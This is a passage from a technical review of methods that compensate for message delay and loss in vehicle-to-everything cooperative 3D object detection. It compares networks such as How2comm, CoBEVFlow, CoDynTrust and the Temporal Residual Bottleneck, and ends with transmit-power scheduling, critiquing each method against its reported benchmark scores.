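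Estimating the rate at the roadside unit instead of in the vehicle raises AP@0.5 by 0.7 points at 100 ms and 3.2 points at 300 ms. The researchers attribute the gain to the raw sweeps, which contain details of motion that compression removes. They add that estimating the rate in the vehicle takes more memory and computing power and works less well when frames go missing. Every frame arrived in these tests, so the table doesn't show the effect of missing frames.

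FFNet sends 0.12 MB per message, twice as much as the same network without prediction. The extra data doesn't explain the gain, since a version that used it for more detailed features scored only 58.0 at 200 ms. FFNet still scored 62.9 at that delay when its message was compressed further, to 17 kB. At the 1.6 Mbit/s implied by the CooperScene measurements, 17 kB would take 85 ms to send, so this is one of the few feature messages that could arrive within a sweep.

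Two results deserve caution. On the strictest measure, 3D AP@0.7, FFNet scores 31.7 at 200 ms, below both late fusion (36.5) and early fusion (38.2). It scores only 30.2 without delay, so prediction doesn't explain the low score. At 300 ms, the four scores listed for the competing network DiscoNet are identical to those of FFNet without prediction, which looks like a copying error.

The tests also cover only a stationary sender. A roadside unit's feature map changes only where something moves, whereas a moving car's feature map changes everywhere unless the car first corrects for its own motion.

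### How2comm sends a flow map

In *How2comm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the sender also estimates motion, but this method does move features between cells. Each sender first converts its recent sweeps to the ego vehicle's coordinates, which removes its own movement. A network then takes the feature maps of these sweeps and outputs a flow map O, with two numbers per cell for the displacement over a fixed time interval, and a scale matrix S, with one number per cell.

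The sender transmits both along with a selection of its features, F. When the ego vehicle fuses the message at time t, it computes

Z = warp(F, (t − t₀) · O) · S

where t₀ is the capture time. The warp shifts the features by the flow times the message age. The scale matrix then strengthens or weakens each cell, so the network can turn down features in places where the shifted result tends to be wrong.

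Like FFNet's, the flow network learns from recordings by comparing predicted features with those the sender later computed, because the datasets have no labels for the motion of each cell. This training should also teach the network to extend the flow ahead of moving cars, since a backward warp would otherwise cut the cars off and increase the loss.

The motion data take up a substantial share of each message. The flow and scale matrix need three 4-byte numbers per grid cell, which comes to 0.30 MB on DAIR-V2X, where the grid has 100 by 252 cells, and 0.42 MB on OPV2V. The supplement to *How2comm* limits each message to about 1 MB because it assumes that an LTE link between vehicles carries 10 MB per second and can deliver 1 MB within one sweep. At the rates measured in CooperScene, 1 MB would take 4 to 13 s. At 1.6 Mbit/s, sending the flow and scale matrix for DAIR-V2X would alone add 1.5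 s to the delay they are meant to correct.

Most of the paper's results are for a delay of 100 ms, with pose noise of 0.2 m and 0.2°. These are the AP@0.7 scores:

| Method | DAIR-V2X | V2XSet | OPV2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle alone | 43.6 | 40.2 | 48.7 |
| V2X-ViT | 40.0 | 61.4 | 66.4 |
| Where2comm | 43.5 | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| How2comm | 47.2 | 67.0 | 72.2 |
| How2comm without the scale matrix | 46.9 | 66.6 | 71.5 |
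| How2comm without self-supervised flow training | 45.8 | 65.8 | 70.4 |

On DAIR-V2X, How2comm is the only one of the three fusion networks that clearly improves on the ego vehicle alone. But the table doesn't show how much of that improvement comes from moving features, because the paper doesn't test a version that leaves them where they were. The scale matrix adds 0.3 to 0.7 points, and the flow training adds 1.2 to 1.9. How2comm also has a new way of selecting features and a new fusion network, and removing parts of these lowers the score about as much as removing the flow training.

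Yang, Yang and colleagues also varied the delay from 0 to 400 ms, and How2comm outperformed the other methods across this range on all three datasets. They plot these results as curves and give only one number: at 400 ms on DAIR-V2X, How2comm's AP@0.7 is 7.5% higher than that of the ego vehicle alone. If this is a relative gain, like the paper's other percentages, the score is about 46.8. That would be only 0.4 points lower than at 100 ms, assuming both tests used the same pose noise.

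The simulation also leaves out the global misalignment that V2X-ViT corrects. According to the supplement, the collaborators' sweeps are already in the ego vehicle's coordinate system at the time of fusion. A real sender would have to convert them before then, so How2comm would need a similar correction when the message arrives.

### Does How2comm assume constant latency?

How2comm's compensation formula allows for varying latency, although Wu, Peng and Yu say in *Fresh2comm* that How2comm assumes a constant one. The formula uses the age t − t₀ of whichever message the ego vehicle is fusing, and each collaborator has its own flow map. If one message is 130 ms old and another is 370 ms old, the formula scales each message's flow to match its age.

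The phrase "fixed time interval" in the paper may have caused the misunderstanding. It refers to the unit in which the sender expresses the flow, like the hour in kilometres per hour. Yang, Yang and colleagues say they predict a flow in this form because the delay between vehicles is uncertain.

The criticism applies better to other parts of the system. The supplement's algorithm uses a single delay and a single capture time for all collaborators. One component combines the received features with the ego vehicle's own maps from every sweep between capture and fusion. If one message is 100 ms old and another is 400 ms old, the algorithm doesn't specify where that history should begin. The scale matrix also doesn't account for a message's age. The sender computes it before the delay is known, and the ego vehicle applies it unchanged at 100 and 400 ms, although a shifted feature is less reliable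 at 400 ms.

Each experiment uses one constant delay for all messages, and neither the paper nor its supplement reports a test with random delays or with senders whose delays differ. So the criticism is accurate for the experiments but wrong for the formula. These results can't confirm that How2comm handles uneven delay, but it may well do so, because the flow comes from the sender's complete history and gaps in reception don't affect it.

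### CoBEVFlow tracks objects at the receiver

CoBEVFlow, by Wei and colleagues, leaves the motion estimate to the ego vehicle and was designed for irregular messages from the start. It also restricts all movement to regions that seem to contain objects:

1. The sender runs a detector on its own feature map. The detected boxes become regions of interest. It sends the features inside them and a list of the boxes, and sets everything else to zero.
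2. The ego vehicle keeps the last few messages from each sender and matches the boxes in successive ones. A match is only possible if the later box lies roughly in front of or behind the earlier one, because cars don't move sideways. Among the possible matches it takes the nearest, and it discards pairs that are too far apart.
3. Each object now has a track, a series of positions and headings at irregular times. The ego vehicle encodes every capture time as a list of sines and cosines and adds it to the position from that time. An attention network then receives the code for the current moment and outputs the object's position and heading at that moment.
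4. The change from the old box to the new one gives the flow for every cell inside the region, including any rotation. Outside the regions the flow is zero.
5. The ego vehicle moves the features forward along the flow, then fuses the maps by keeping the larger of each pair of numbers.

The capture times let the attention network distinguish a gap left by a missing message from a sudden increase in speed. The network also doesn't have to assume constant speed. With three or more positions, it could learn that a car covering less and less ground is braking. Wei and colleagues don't report separate results for braking cars, so it is unclear how well this works.

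Long gaps between messages are a bigger problem for the matching step. Suppose two cars are driving at 10 m/s with 8 m between their centres, and the next message comes 500 ms later. Each car has moved 5 m, so the rear car is now only 3 m from where the front car used to be. A search for the nearest box would match the front car's old box to the rear car's new one, and the front car would appear to have reversed. This can happen whenever cars move more than half their spacing between messages.

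The table gives CoBEVFlow's scores with irregular delays, on the simulated IRV2V dataset and on DAIR-V2X:

| Average delay | IRV2V AP@0.5 | IRV2V AP@0.7 | DAIR-V2X AP@0.5 | DAIR-V2X AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.864 | 0.827 | 0.807 | 0.662 |
| 100 ms | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.621 |
| 200 ms | 0.834 | 0.761 | 0.749 | 0.601 |
| 300 ms | 0.831 | 0.757 | 0.738 | 0.599 |
| 400 ms | 0.812 | 0.714 | 0.728 | 0.592 |
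| 500 ms | 0.815 | 0.687 | 0.726 | 0.588 |
| Ego vehicle alone | 0.640 | 0.535 | 0.674 | 0.587 |

On IRV2V, the method's AP@0.7 at 300 ms is almost twice that of Where2comm without any correction. It is also higher on the simulated V2XSet, at 0.776 compared with 0.542 for Where2comm at the same delay.

The results on real recordings are less encouraging. On DAIR-V2X at 500 ms, AP@0.7 is practically the same as for the ego vehicle alone, so the roadside unit's features no longer help to place boxes accurately. They still help to find cars, since AP@0.5 remains 0.052 higher. A later re-run by other researchers didn't reproduce CoBEVFlow's small lead over SyncNet on this dataset.

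Much of the drop in scores on DAIR-V2X comes in the first 100 ms of delay, but delay may not be the only cause. Without delay, CoBEVFlow, Where2comm and Where2comm with SyncNet have identical scores on each dataset, which suggests that Wei and colleagues ran the same network for all three and switched the corrections on only when there was a delay. If so, the drop between no delay and 100 ms also includes any harm from the correction itself.

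### Features or boxes?

If the ego vehicle already has a predicted box for every object, it could use those boxes directly instead of moving features. Wei and colleagues tested both approaches on IRV2V and also compared their matching step with the Hungarian method.

| What the ego vehicle moves | Matching | AP@0.5 / AP@0.7 at 300 ms | AP@0.5 / AP@0.7 at 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Hungarian | 0.747 / 0.595 | 0.668 / 0.438 |
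| Boxes | CoBEVFlow's | 0.764 / 0.611 | 0.571 / 0.399 |
| Features | Hungarian | 0.779 / 0.690 | 0.739 / 0.614 |
| Features | CoBEVFlow's | 0.831 / 0.757 | 0.815 / 0.687 |

Moving features is better than moving boxes in every comparison. With CoBEVFlow's own matching, the difference in AP@0.7 at 300 ms is 0.146. About half of this is probably unrelated to delay, because late fusion was already 0.076 behind on fresh messages. The rest may come from the final detector, which can correct a small position error by combining moved features with the ego vehicle's own, while a moved box keeps its error.

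The matching results are harder to explain. CoBEVFlow's matching raises the scores for features at both delays, but with boxes at 500 ms it lowers AP@0.5 by almost 0.1. Wrong matches across long gaps would explain the drop for boxes, but they should also have lowered the scores for features.

CoBEVFlow's accuracy depends heavily on good poses. At an average delay of 300 ms on IRV2V, pose noise of 0.4 m and 0.4° reduced its AP@0.7 from 0.757 to 0.570. Where2comm with SyncNet fell only from 0.549 to 0.527, so most of CoBEVFlow's lead disappeared. On DAIR-V2X, SyncNet was slightly ahead at that noise level (0.567 against 0.560). Pose noise may hurt CoBEVFlow more because pose errors look like motion. If two messages 100 ms apart have independent errors of 0.4 m, a parked car seems to move by roughly 0.57 m between them, a speed of almost 6 m/s.

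Relying on regions also means that the ego vehicle never receives anything the sender's detector misses, so CoBEVFlow loses part of the advantage that intermediate fusion has over late fusion.

### Newer ways to estimate and use motion

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2025) raise that objection to CoBEVFlow in *DATA*. They also argue that because FFNet learns from the whole map at once, the background dominates its training and the motion of individual cars counts for too little. Their network moves the whole map but compares predicted and true features within small windows. On DAIR-V2X at a delay of 300 ms, this raised AP@0.5 from 77.1 to 77.8.

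DATA also divides the work between sender and receiver. The sender estimates motion from its last two frames and moves the features forward by a standard step. The ego vehicle estimates the motion again, compares the two estimates, and combines the result with the message's age to decide how far to move the features in a second step. Because this distance isn't simply proportional to age, the network could in principle account for slowing traffic. But it uses one scaling factor for the whole scene, so it can't reduce the movement for a braking car without also reducing it for the cars around it.

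At a 300 ms delay, the first step alone, which doesn't use the message age, raised AP@0.5 from 71.7 to 76.8, and the second added only another point. The first step can work well without the age when every message in a test is equally late, because a standard step can suit that delay reasonably well. The second step might matter much more when delays are uneven.

With a 500 ms delay, DATA scored 75.6 and FFNet 72.2. DATA already led by 2.8 points without delay, so the delay widened the gap by only 0.6 points. The rest of the lead comes from DATA's other components, which reduce differences between the agents' sensors and sharpen the features of objects.

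Two other methods from 2025 leave late features in place and change where the fusion network reads them. *Latency Robust Cooperative Perception using Asynchronous Feature Fusion* (Wang and Nordström, 2025) introduced LRCP, which predicts a flow from stored feature maps for any delay, not only a whole number of frames. The flow then guides the network's attention. To fill a cell that a moving car now occupies, the network reads the late features at the car's old position. It never builds a corrected map that could contain misplaced copies. In the fixed-delay tests by Yazgan and colleagues, LRCP lost little accuracy up to 300 ms but much more at 500 ms.

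*TraF-Align* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025) predicts a path for each object from past observations up to the ego vehicle's current time. The network uses points along the path to choose which past features to combine, so it can collect evidence from several old positions of the same car. Unlike a single shift, a path can also bend. The supplement reports that removing components made little difference with synchronous messages, but the full design had a clear advantage when messages were 400 ms late.

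Kong and colleagues reproduce TraF-Align's published scores:

| Delay | V2V4Real AP@0.5 | V2V4Real AP@0.7 | DAIR-V2X-Seq AP@0.5 | DAIR-V2X-Seq AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 74.3 | 44.1 | 76.9 | 58.3 |
| 100 ms | 73.0 | 40.0 | 74.0 | 53.7 |
| 200 ms | 71.5 | 39.5 | 72.7 | 52.8 |
| 300 ms | 70.1 | 39.0 | 71.7 | 52.3 |
| 400 ms | 69.4 | 38.5 | 71.2 | 52.0 |

TraF-Align's AP@0.5 on V2V4Real falls by 4.9 points over 400 ms, compared with 12.5 for Where2comm. At AP@0.7, however, about three quarters of its loss comes in the first 100 ms, and CoBEVFlow's loss on DAIR-V2X also comes largely in that interval. Wrong speed estimates are unlikely to explain this early loss, because the errors they cause grow with the message's age. Any delay seems to reduce precision somewhat, even after correction. The absolute scores also depend on the set-up. When Li and colleagues ran TraF-Align on V2V4Real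 with a 100 ms delay, its AP@0.7 was 50.8 instead of 40.0.

Li and colleagues designed CoAnchor for messages that are both late and misplaced because of pose errors. The ego vehicle matches its own earlier detections with the boxes in the late message, and uses the short tracks of the matched objects to correct the relative pose. CoAnchor then returns to a simple motion model and moves each received object forward at constant velocity. If the ego vehicle can see the object now, it compares the predicted position with the observed one. It corrects the prediction if the two are close, and stops using that object as a reference for the pose if they are far apart. Finally, it cuts out the rectangle of features around each old box and moves it to the predicted position without using a trained network.

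The table compares CoAnchor with two existing methods run in sequence, CoAlign to correct the pose and then TraF-Align to compensate for the delay. Scores are AP@0.5 on V2V4Real.

| Delay | Pose noise | CoAlign, then TraF-Align | CoAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 0.9 m, 0.9° | 56.3 | 67.8 |
| 200 ms | 0.6 m, 0.6° | 61.0 | 67.0 |
| 300 ms | 0.3 m, 0.3° | 66.2 | 66.7 |

CoAnchor's lead over TraF-Align shrinks from 11.5 points to 0.5 as the pose noise falls and the delay grows. Its advantage evidently comes from pose correction, and its constant-velocity step is about as good as TraF-Align's learned paths. CoAnchor is also faster, taking 52 ms per frame compared with 122 ms for TraF-Align in the same tests, so its detections are 70 ms more recent when the vehicle acts on them.

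The check against current detections partly solves the problem of the braking car, because an ego vehicle that can see the car braking can move the features back to the right place. In simulation on OPV2V, with a 200 ms delay and pose noise of 0.6 m and 0.6°, removing this correction lowered AP@0.7 from 88.0 to 85.3. If the car is hidden, CoAnchor keeps the constant-velocity prediction, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may be inadequate for long delays or abrupt movements.

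## Deciding how far to trust an old message

Correcting late information for movement does harm when the motion estimate is wrong, for example when pose noise makes a parked car appear to move. The ego vehicle therefore needs a way to limit the influence of that information.

The receiving vehicle can give old messages less weight, give less weight to the parts that seem unreliable, or ignore the message and rely on its own sensors. Suppose a 300 ms old message contains a parked van in plain view and a distant car that returned only four lidar points. Weighting by age reduces the influence of both detections equally, even though the delay doesn't make the parked van's position less accurate. Weighting by estimated uncertainty can preserve the van's influence and reduce the car's. Ignoring the message discards both detections, along with anything that only the sender can detect.

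### Weighting by age and reliability

Han and colleagues combine age with an estimate of reliability. After compensating for delay, the ego vehicle gives each region of features from sender l the weight

α_l = c_l · exp(−A_l) / Σ_k c_k · exp(−A_k)

Here A_l is the predicted age of the features on delivery, apparently in seconds, and c_l is a reliability between 0 and 1. The sum runs over all the senders, so their weights add up to 1. The ego vehicle then adds the weighted features to its own.

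Age has only a mild effect in this formula. If three equally reliable messages are 50, 150 and 400 ms old, their weights are 0.38, 0.35 and 0.27. With a single sender, the weight is always 1 because the numerator and denominator are the same. The formula can therefore give one collaborator more weight than another, but it can't reduce their combined influence when all their messages are old.

The reliability is

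c = exp(−(σ_space² + v² · σ_t²) / τ²)

where σ_space is the uncertainty in position, v the object's speed, σ_t the uncertainty in timing and τ a constant. A timing uncertainty of 20 ms adds 0.5 m of position uncertainty for a car at 25 m/s and none for a stationary object. But σ_t measures how well the clocks agree, not how old the message is. If a car brakes after the capture, an accurate timestamp still gives its features a high reliability.

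On V2X-Sim, the complete system outperformed CoBEVFlow and SyncNet, but Han and colleagues did not test it without the weighting. Turning off both clock synchronisation and the age calculation lowered AP@0.7 by 7 to 8 points. Clock error alone is unlikely to explain this loss, since two of the simulated clocks differed by at most about 20 ms, and a car at 10 m/s moves 0.2 m in that time. The missing age input to the compensation network is a more plausible cause.

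The weighting also did not protect the system from very old messages. With a time offset of seven frames, AP@0.5 stayed below 0.2. The training may add to the problem because its target is the ego vehicle's own feature map. A network that matched this target perfectly would erase every object that only the collaborators can detect.

### CoDynTrust

CoDynTrust bases its weights mainly on how certain the sender's detector was:

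1. The sender runs the last stage of its detector several times, switching off a different random part of the network each time. The spread of the results shows how unsure the network is. Extra outputs estimate the noise in each box's position, heading and confidence.
2. The sender transmits the boxes, their uncertainties and the features inside them.
3. The ego vehicle matches the boxes in the last two messages as CoBEVFlow does, then moves the features in a straight line at the estimated velocity.
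4. A small network converts the average confidence and uncertainty of each matched pair into a trust value between 0 and 1. The ego vehicle multiplies this value by exp(−0.02 · Δt), where Δt is the message age, and scales the features by the result.
5. A fusion network combines the average and the maximum of all the vehicles' features, using learned weights.

Xu and colleagues don't give the unit of Δt in the fourth step. If it is seconds, an age of 500 ms reduces trust by 1%. If it is frames of 100 ms, the reduction is about 10%. If it is milliseconds, the features are reduced to almost nothing, which seems unlikely given the method's good scores. Trust therefore probably depends little on age and mostly on how well the sender detected the object at capture. It can't account for what the object did afterwards. If a car in plain view brakes hard after capture, its uncertainty is low but its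 predicted position is wrong.

Xu and colleagues tested CoDynTrust with irregular delays on three datasets. These are AP@0.7 scores:

| Dataset | Ego vehicle alone | CoBEVFlow, no delay | CoBEVFlow, 500 ms | CoDynTrust, no delay | CoDynTrust, 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIR-V2X | 0.496 | 0.663 | 0.621 | 0.700 | 0.637 |
| V2XSet | 0.520 | 0.811 | 0.734 | 0.836 | 0.758 |
| OPV2V Culver City | 0.521 | 0.783 | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.783 |

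CoDynTrust leads throughout, but delay widens its lead only on OPV2V. On DAIR-V2X, delay shrinks the lead from 0.037 to 0.016, so a large part of the advantage there is unrelated to old messages.

The component tests on DAIR-V2X show a similar pattern. The trust value raised the starting score of 0.626 by 0.007, and the new fusion network added another 0.010. Xu and colleagues also rescale some of their uncertainties using statistics from the test set, which a vehicle on the road would not have. In the later re-run, CoDynTrust scored below both SyncNet and CoBEVFlow on this dataset, so even the small gain from trust is uncertain.

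### Checking late features against the present

The ego vehicle's current view provides evidence that the sender didn't have when it captured its data. In EgoRefine, a network compares the motion estimated from the ego vehicle's features with the motion estimated from the late features. From this comparison and the amount of correction the late features needed, it computes a gate G between 0 and 1 for each cell. It then multiplies the ego vehicle's features by G and the late features by 1 − G.

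On DAIR-V2X-Seq, this gate raised AP@0.7 by an average of 0.7 points, compared with 1.8 points for EgoRefine's improved alignment. The gate added 1.0 point both without delay and at 400 ms, and less at the delays in between, so its benefit isn't specific to delayed messages.

Disagreement between the two views is hard to interpret. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the features can differ either because the late ones are misplaced or because the sender sees something that the ego vehicle cannot. Their motion cues help if both can see the object. If the object is hidden from the ego vehicle, it has no current motion to compare, and a gate that gives less weight to all features that disagree would suppress the most useful part of the message.

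Agreement over time can also expose wrong matches in a pose correction. In an example from Li and colleagues, the wrongly matched pair of boxes that caused most of the error also had the worst agreement over time.

### When a message doesn't arrive

*Interruption-Aware Cooperative Perception for V2X Communication-Aided Autonomous Driving* (Ren, Lei and colleagues, 2023) defines an interruption as a time step at which one agent can't receive another's message. With a constant delay of 300 ms, the ego vehicle still gets a new capture every sweep, and each one is 300 ms old. If a link without delay loses three messages in a row, those three captures never arrive, and the age of the newest capture received rises to 100, 200 and 300 ms, then returns to zero.

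If the ego vehicle fuses only the messages that arrive for the current sweep, a gap between messages makes a hidden car disappear rather than appear in the wrong place. Reusing the last message prevents this, but its delay grows with every sweep until a new one arrives.

Ren and colleagues' V2X-INCOP system fills gaps using the ego vehicle's last three fused maps, which it stores. These maps contain the ego vehicle's own features and whatever the collaborators sent. A network predicts a current map from them, and the ego vehicle fuses the prediction as if it came from an additional collaborator. Attention weights determine how much each source counts in each cell, so the ego vehicle can rely on its own features where the prediction looks poor.

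During training, a second network that receives every message provides the target for the prediction. Up to 20% of messages are missing at first, and this limit gradually rises.

Ren and colleagues tested loss rates from 0 to 90%. On average over these rates, V2X-INCOP outperformed the ego vehicle alone by up to 14.06% on OPV2V, 13.9% on V2X-Sim and 12.07% on DAIR-V2X. Storing more than three maps helped only slightly.

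Each message in these tests is lost independently of the others, which makes gaps easier to fill. At a loss rate of 50%, at least one of a sender's last four messages arrives 94% of the time, but a lorry that blocks the signal for a second would remove ten messages in a row. The messages that do arrive are also on time, so the tests don't cover a link that is both slow and unreliable. Like CATNet, V2X-INCOP fuses the senders' features before predicting, so it couldn't easily correct each sender for a different delay.

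### Falling back on the ego vehicle's own sensors

Ignoring late messages guarantees that collaboration never makes detection worse, but whether this would help depends on the data and the scoring threshold. Kong and colleagues list eight fusion networks besides TraF-Align and their own. On V2V4Real, four of the eight had a lower AP@0.7 than the ego vehicle alone at a delay of 100 ms, and all eight did at 300 ms. But all eight still had a higher AP@0.5 than the ego vehicle alone at 400 ms. On DAIR-V2X-Seq, none scored below the ego vehicle alone at either threshold.

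A fixed age limit would therefore discard many detections to avoid some inaccurate boxes. *Agentic LinkDreamer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the ego vehicle choose in every frame whether to use its own sensors alone, move the last received features forward, or use features predicted by a recurrent network. If the link is working, the vehicle can instead request a small or a large update.

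A controller with graded if-then rules makes the choice. Its inputs include the link quality, the age of the stored data, the estimated uncertainty of the prediction and how much the sender is likely to add. It rejects any prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit.

The table gives scores for frames during simulated link failures on V2X-Real:

| Method | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Every message arrives | 91.60 | 77.44 |
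| Ego vehicle alone | 83.40 | 65.59 |
| Last features moved forward | 85.10 | 70.80 |
| Predicted features in every frame | 86.45 | 62.70 |
| Updates on a fixed schedule | 89.10 | 72.47 |
| LinkDreamer | 90.95 | 73.31 |

Always using predicted features helps the ego vehicle find other vehicles but makes its bounding boxes less accurate than those it produces alone. This is the strongest evidence here for rejecting some predictions.

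LinkDreamer's own score of 90.95 is harder to interpret. Its rules allow no updates while the link is down, which leaves three options, and none of them scores above 86.45 by itself. Choosing well among them could raise the score, but this increase is surprisingly large. The fixed schedule's score of 89.10 on the same frames is also hard to explain if the link was down. Some of the gain may come from differences in training or in how the frames were counted.

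The benefit of prediction did not fade in longer failures. AP@0.5 with prediction fell from 87.3 in the first two frames of a failure to 82.8 after seven to ten, but a system that used no collaborator features during the failure fell just as much, from 83.1 to 78.2. Both evidently fell because longer failures happened in harder scenes.

### The Temporal Residual Bottleneck

Instead of choosing between an old feature and a predicted one, Yazgan and colleagues keep the old feature and allow only a limited change to it. Their Temporal Residual Bottleneck works as follows:

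1. The ego vehicle takes the sender's newest feature map, S, and converts it from the sender's pose at capture to its current pose. The result, B, is the anchor. It accounts for the sender's movement but not for the movement of other objects.
2. A recurrent network reads the last four maps and their ages. It outputs R, an estimate of what has changed.
3. A small convolutional network computes a correction D. Its inputs are R, the difference S − B, the difference S − (B + R), and a map of where the detector has probably found objects.
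4. A gate G, between 0 and 1 in each cell, limits the correction to the surroundings of detected objects. Elsewhere it lets through only 5%.

The final feature map is

F = B + G · D

If a cell has an anchor value of 0.2 and a proposed correction of 0.6, the result is 0.8 when the gate is fully open and 0.23 when it is almost closed.

The correction starts at zero, so the output initially equals the anchor. Training then penalises corrections that point in the wrong direction, fail to reduce the error, or are more than 1.5 times as large as necessary. These penalties discourage harmful corrections but, as Yazgan and colleagues note, give no formal guarantee.

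### What the anchor does on DAIR-V2X

The collaborator in DAIR-V2X is a fixed roadside unit, so its current pose is the same as its pose at capture. Apart from any noise in the recorded poses, the anchor is therefore the old feature map. The later conversion to the ego vehicle's coordinates still accounts for the ego vehicle's movement. Two inputs to the correction network also become redundant, since S − B is zero and S − (B + R) is −R.

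The gate also reaches less far here, because it opens around each object's old position and its pose-corrected position, plus a margin, and the two positions are identical. A margin of four 0.8 m cells would extend 3.2 m. A car at 10 m/s moves 5 m in 500 ms, so the gate would block most of the correction at the front of the car's current position.

Even so, at an irregular delay of 300 ms, the anchor alone beat the re-run versions of SyncNet, CoBEVFlow and CoDynTrust by 0.016 to 0.036 in AP@0.7, although all three try to correct for movement. Pose correction can't explain this advantage.

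Training with random delays may explain much of it. Yazgan and colleagues trained with binomial probabilities from 0.05 to 0.30, which correspond to average delays of about 50 to 300 ms if there are ten trials. If they trained the anchor-only version the same way, its fusion and detection layers could learn to compensate for displaced features, for example by relying on the ego vehicle's features for exact positions. Their component tests don't include an anchor trained only on punctual messages, so the size of this effect is unknown.

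### How much compensation could gain

The component tests also include corrections that use information unavailable on the road. All scores are for DAIR-V2X at an irregular delay of 300 ms.

| Version | AP@0.5 | AP@0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 0.740 | 0.622 |
| Correction without the recurrent network | 0.747 | 0.628 |
| Recurrent network without the correction network | 0.748 | 0.630 |
| Full method without the gate | 0.751 | 0.630 |
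| Full method | 0.765 | 0.640 |
| Features moved along predicted motion | 0.751 | 0.631 |
| Features moved along annotated tracks | 0.768 | 0.645 |
| Ideal correction | 0.776 | 0.660 |

The ideal correction, which uses the sender's true current features, improves on the anchor by only 0.038. This is roughly the most that compensation could gain in this system. The full method achieves 47% of that gain, and moving features along predicted motion achieves 24%.

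With tracks derived from the dataset's annotations, moving the features captures 61%. Methods that move features would therefore gain about 0.014 from better matching and more accurate positions. The remaining 0.015 probably reflects changes that can't be inferred from earlier positions, such as a car that braked or came into view after the capture, or a vehicle that now shows a different side to the lidar.

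The smaller differences are uncertain. The full method scored 0.009 higher than predicted motion, which is less than the difference Zhao and colleagues found between two training runs of one network. A correction can also fail to help. With two stored maps instead of four, the full method scored 0.620, slightly below the anchor alone.

The potential gain may be small only on DAIR-V2X and only when a single score combines parked and moving vehicles. Compensation made a far larger difference on the simulated IRV2V dataset, where most vehicles are moving.

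### The cost when messages are on time

On DAIR-V2X, the Temporal Residual Bottleneck is slightly less accurate than some other methods when messages are on time. Its AP@0.7 is 0.005 below LRCP's and 0.024 below that of the re-run SyncNet. At an irregular delay of 500 ms, its AP@0.7 is 0.024 above LRCP's and 0.032 above SyncNet's. On OPV2V, where the collaborators move, the method had the highest score both with and without delay.

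Yazgan and colleagues attribute the loss on punctual messages mainly to the mix of training data. They trained the network further on 10% punctual and 90% delayed examples, which raised its score without delay by 0.005, level with LRCP. Its scores at 300 and 500 ms also rose, by 0.008 and 0.006. A trade-off between punctual and delayed examples would not by itself explain why adding punctual ones improved the delayed scores more than the punctual score, so the extra training itself may have helped.

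## Reducing delay and its spread before messages arrive

Every correction for movement works better on a fresher message, and some causes of delay are avoidable. The capture offset is probably the easiest to reduce. *CoInfra* (Ning, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes 14 roadside units in Waterloo, Canada, whose lidars and cameras capture together every 100 ms. When the units captured independently, their captures of the same scene were up to almost 100 ms apart. Triggering them together kept the gap below 20 ms, in which a car at 10 m/s moves 0.2 m.

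Other methods reduce the time messages spend waiting to be sent or being sent over the radio link by changing vehicles' transmission power, which vehicles send, and the order in which they send.

### Shifting power from the best link to the worst

*Fresh2comm* includes a method for setting transmit power. Wu, Peng and Yu assume that several vehicles transmit at once on one channel, so each signal interferes with the others. They look for the powers that minimise the largest transmission delay between any two vehicles. All messages are the same size, so this is equivalent to maximising the lowest SINR:

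1. Start with a transmit power for every pair of sender and receiver.
2. Calculate the SINR of every link from the distances between vehicles.
3. Lower the power on the link with the highest SINR and raise it on the link with the lowest.
4. Adjust the powers so that no vehicle exceeds its total limit.
5. Repeat until the result is good enough or the iterations run out.

Suppose the white car is 50 m from the blue car and a connected van is 108 m away. Both send the blue car 1.06 MB at the same time over a 10 MHz channel, the message size and bandwidth that Wu, Peng and Yu use. If received power falls with the cube of distance and background noise is negligible, the transmission-time formula gives these delays:

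| White car's power relative to the van's | SINR, white car | SINR, van | Delay, white car | Delay, van |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 | 0.1 | 0.25 s | 6.2 s |
| About a third | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.41 s | 2.1 s |
| A tenth | 1 | 1 | 0.85 s | 0.85 s |

As long as the van's message is slower, reducing the white car's power shortens the longest delay. The longest delay is therefore shortest when the two delays are equal, unless a power limit prevents them from being equal. The average delay also falls, from 3.2 s to 0.85 s, because the van's delay decreases by far more than the white car's increases.

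Wu, Peng and Yu simulated this with vehicle positions from DAIR-V2X. They compared their method with splitting each vehicle's power equally and with a slow genetic search for the best powers.

| Vehicles on the channel | Mean delay, equal split | Mean delay, their method | Mean delay, genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.2 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| 4 | 7.34 | 0.184 | 0.176 |
| 5 | 44.3 | 0.258 | 0.251 |

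The paper gives no unit, but it must be seconds, because the text describes a remaining gap of 0.06 as several tens of milliseconds. The spread also shrinks, with the standard deviation for five vehicles falling from about 170 s to 0.08 s.

### Effect on detection

Wu, Peng and Yu then used the calculated delays to test a Where2comm network on OPV2V, with a new detection every 0.1 s. They repeated the test with messages cut to about a fifth of their size, because Where2comm sends only about that share of its features.

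| Vehicles | Message size | AP@0.3, equal split | AP@0.3, their method | AP@0.7, equal split | AP@0.7, their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Full | 0.843 | 0.947 | 0.434 | 0.623 |
| 4 | Full | 0.729 | 0.865 | 0.449 | 0.469 |
| 5 | Full | 0.501 | 0.799 | 0.201 | 0.138 |
| 3 | A fifth | 0.912 | 0.946 | 0.507 | 0.517 |
| 4 | A fifth | 0.785 | 0.897 | 0.510 | 0.633 |
| 5 | A fifth | 0.529 | 0.905 | 0.218 | 0.608 |

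With five vehicles and full-size messages, the power method finds far more objects but places them less accurately, probably because evening out the delays leaves no message fresh enough for the strict AP@0.7 threshold. Smaller messages remove this drawback. If delays on OPV2V resemble those on DAIR-V2X, smaller messages cut the mean delay from 0.26 s to about 0.06 s with the power method, which is less than one lidar sweep. With an equal split, they cut it from 44 s to about 9.5 s, which is still far too long for detecting moving cars. This would explain why smaller messages raised AP@0.7 by 0.47 with the power method and by only 0.017 without it.

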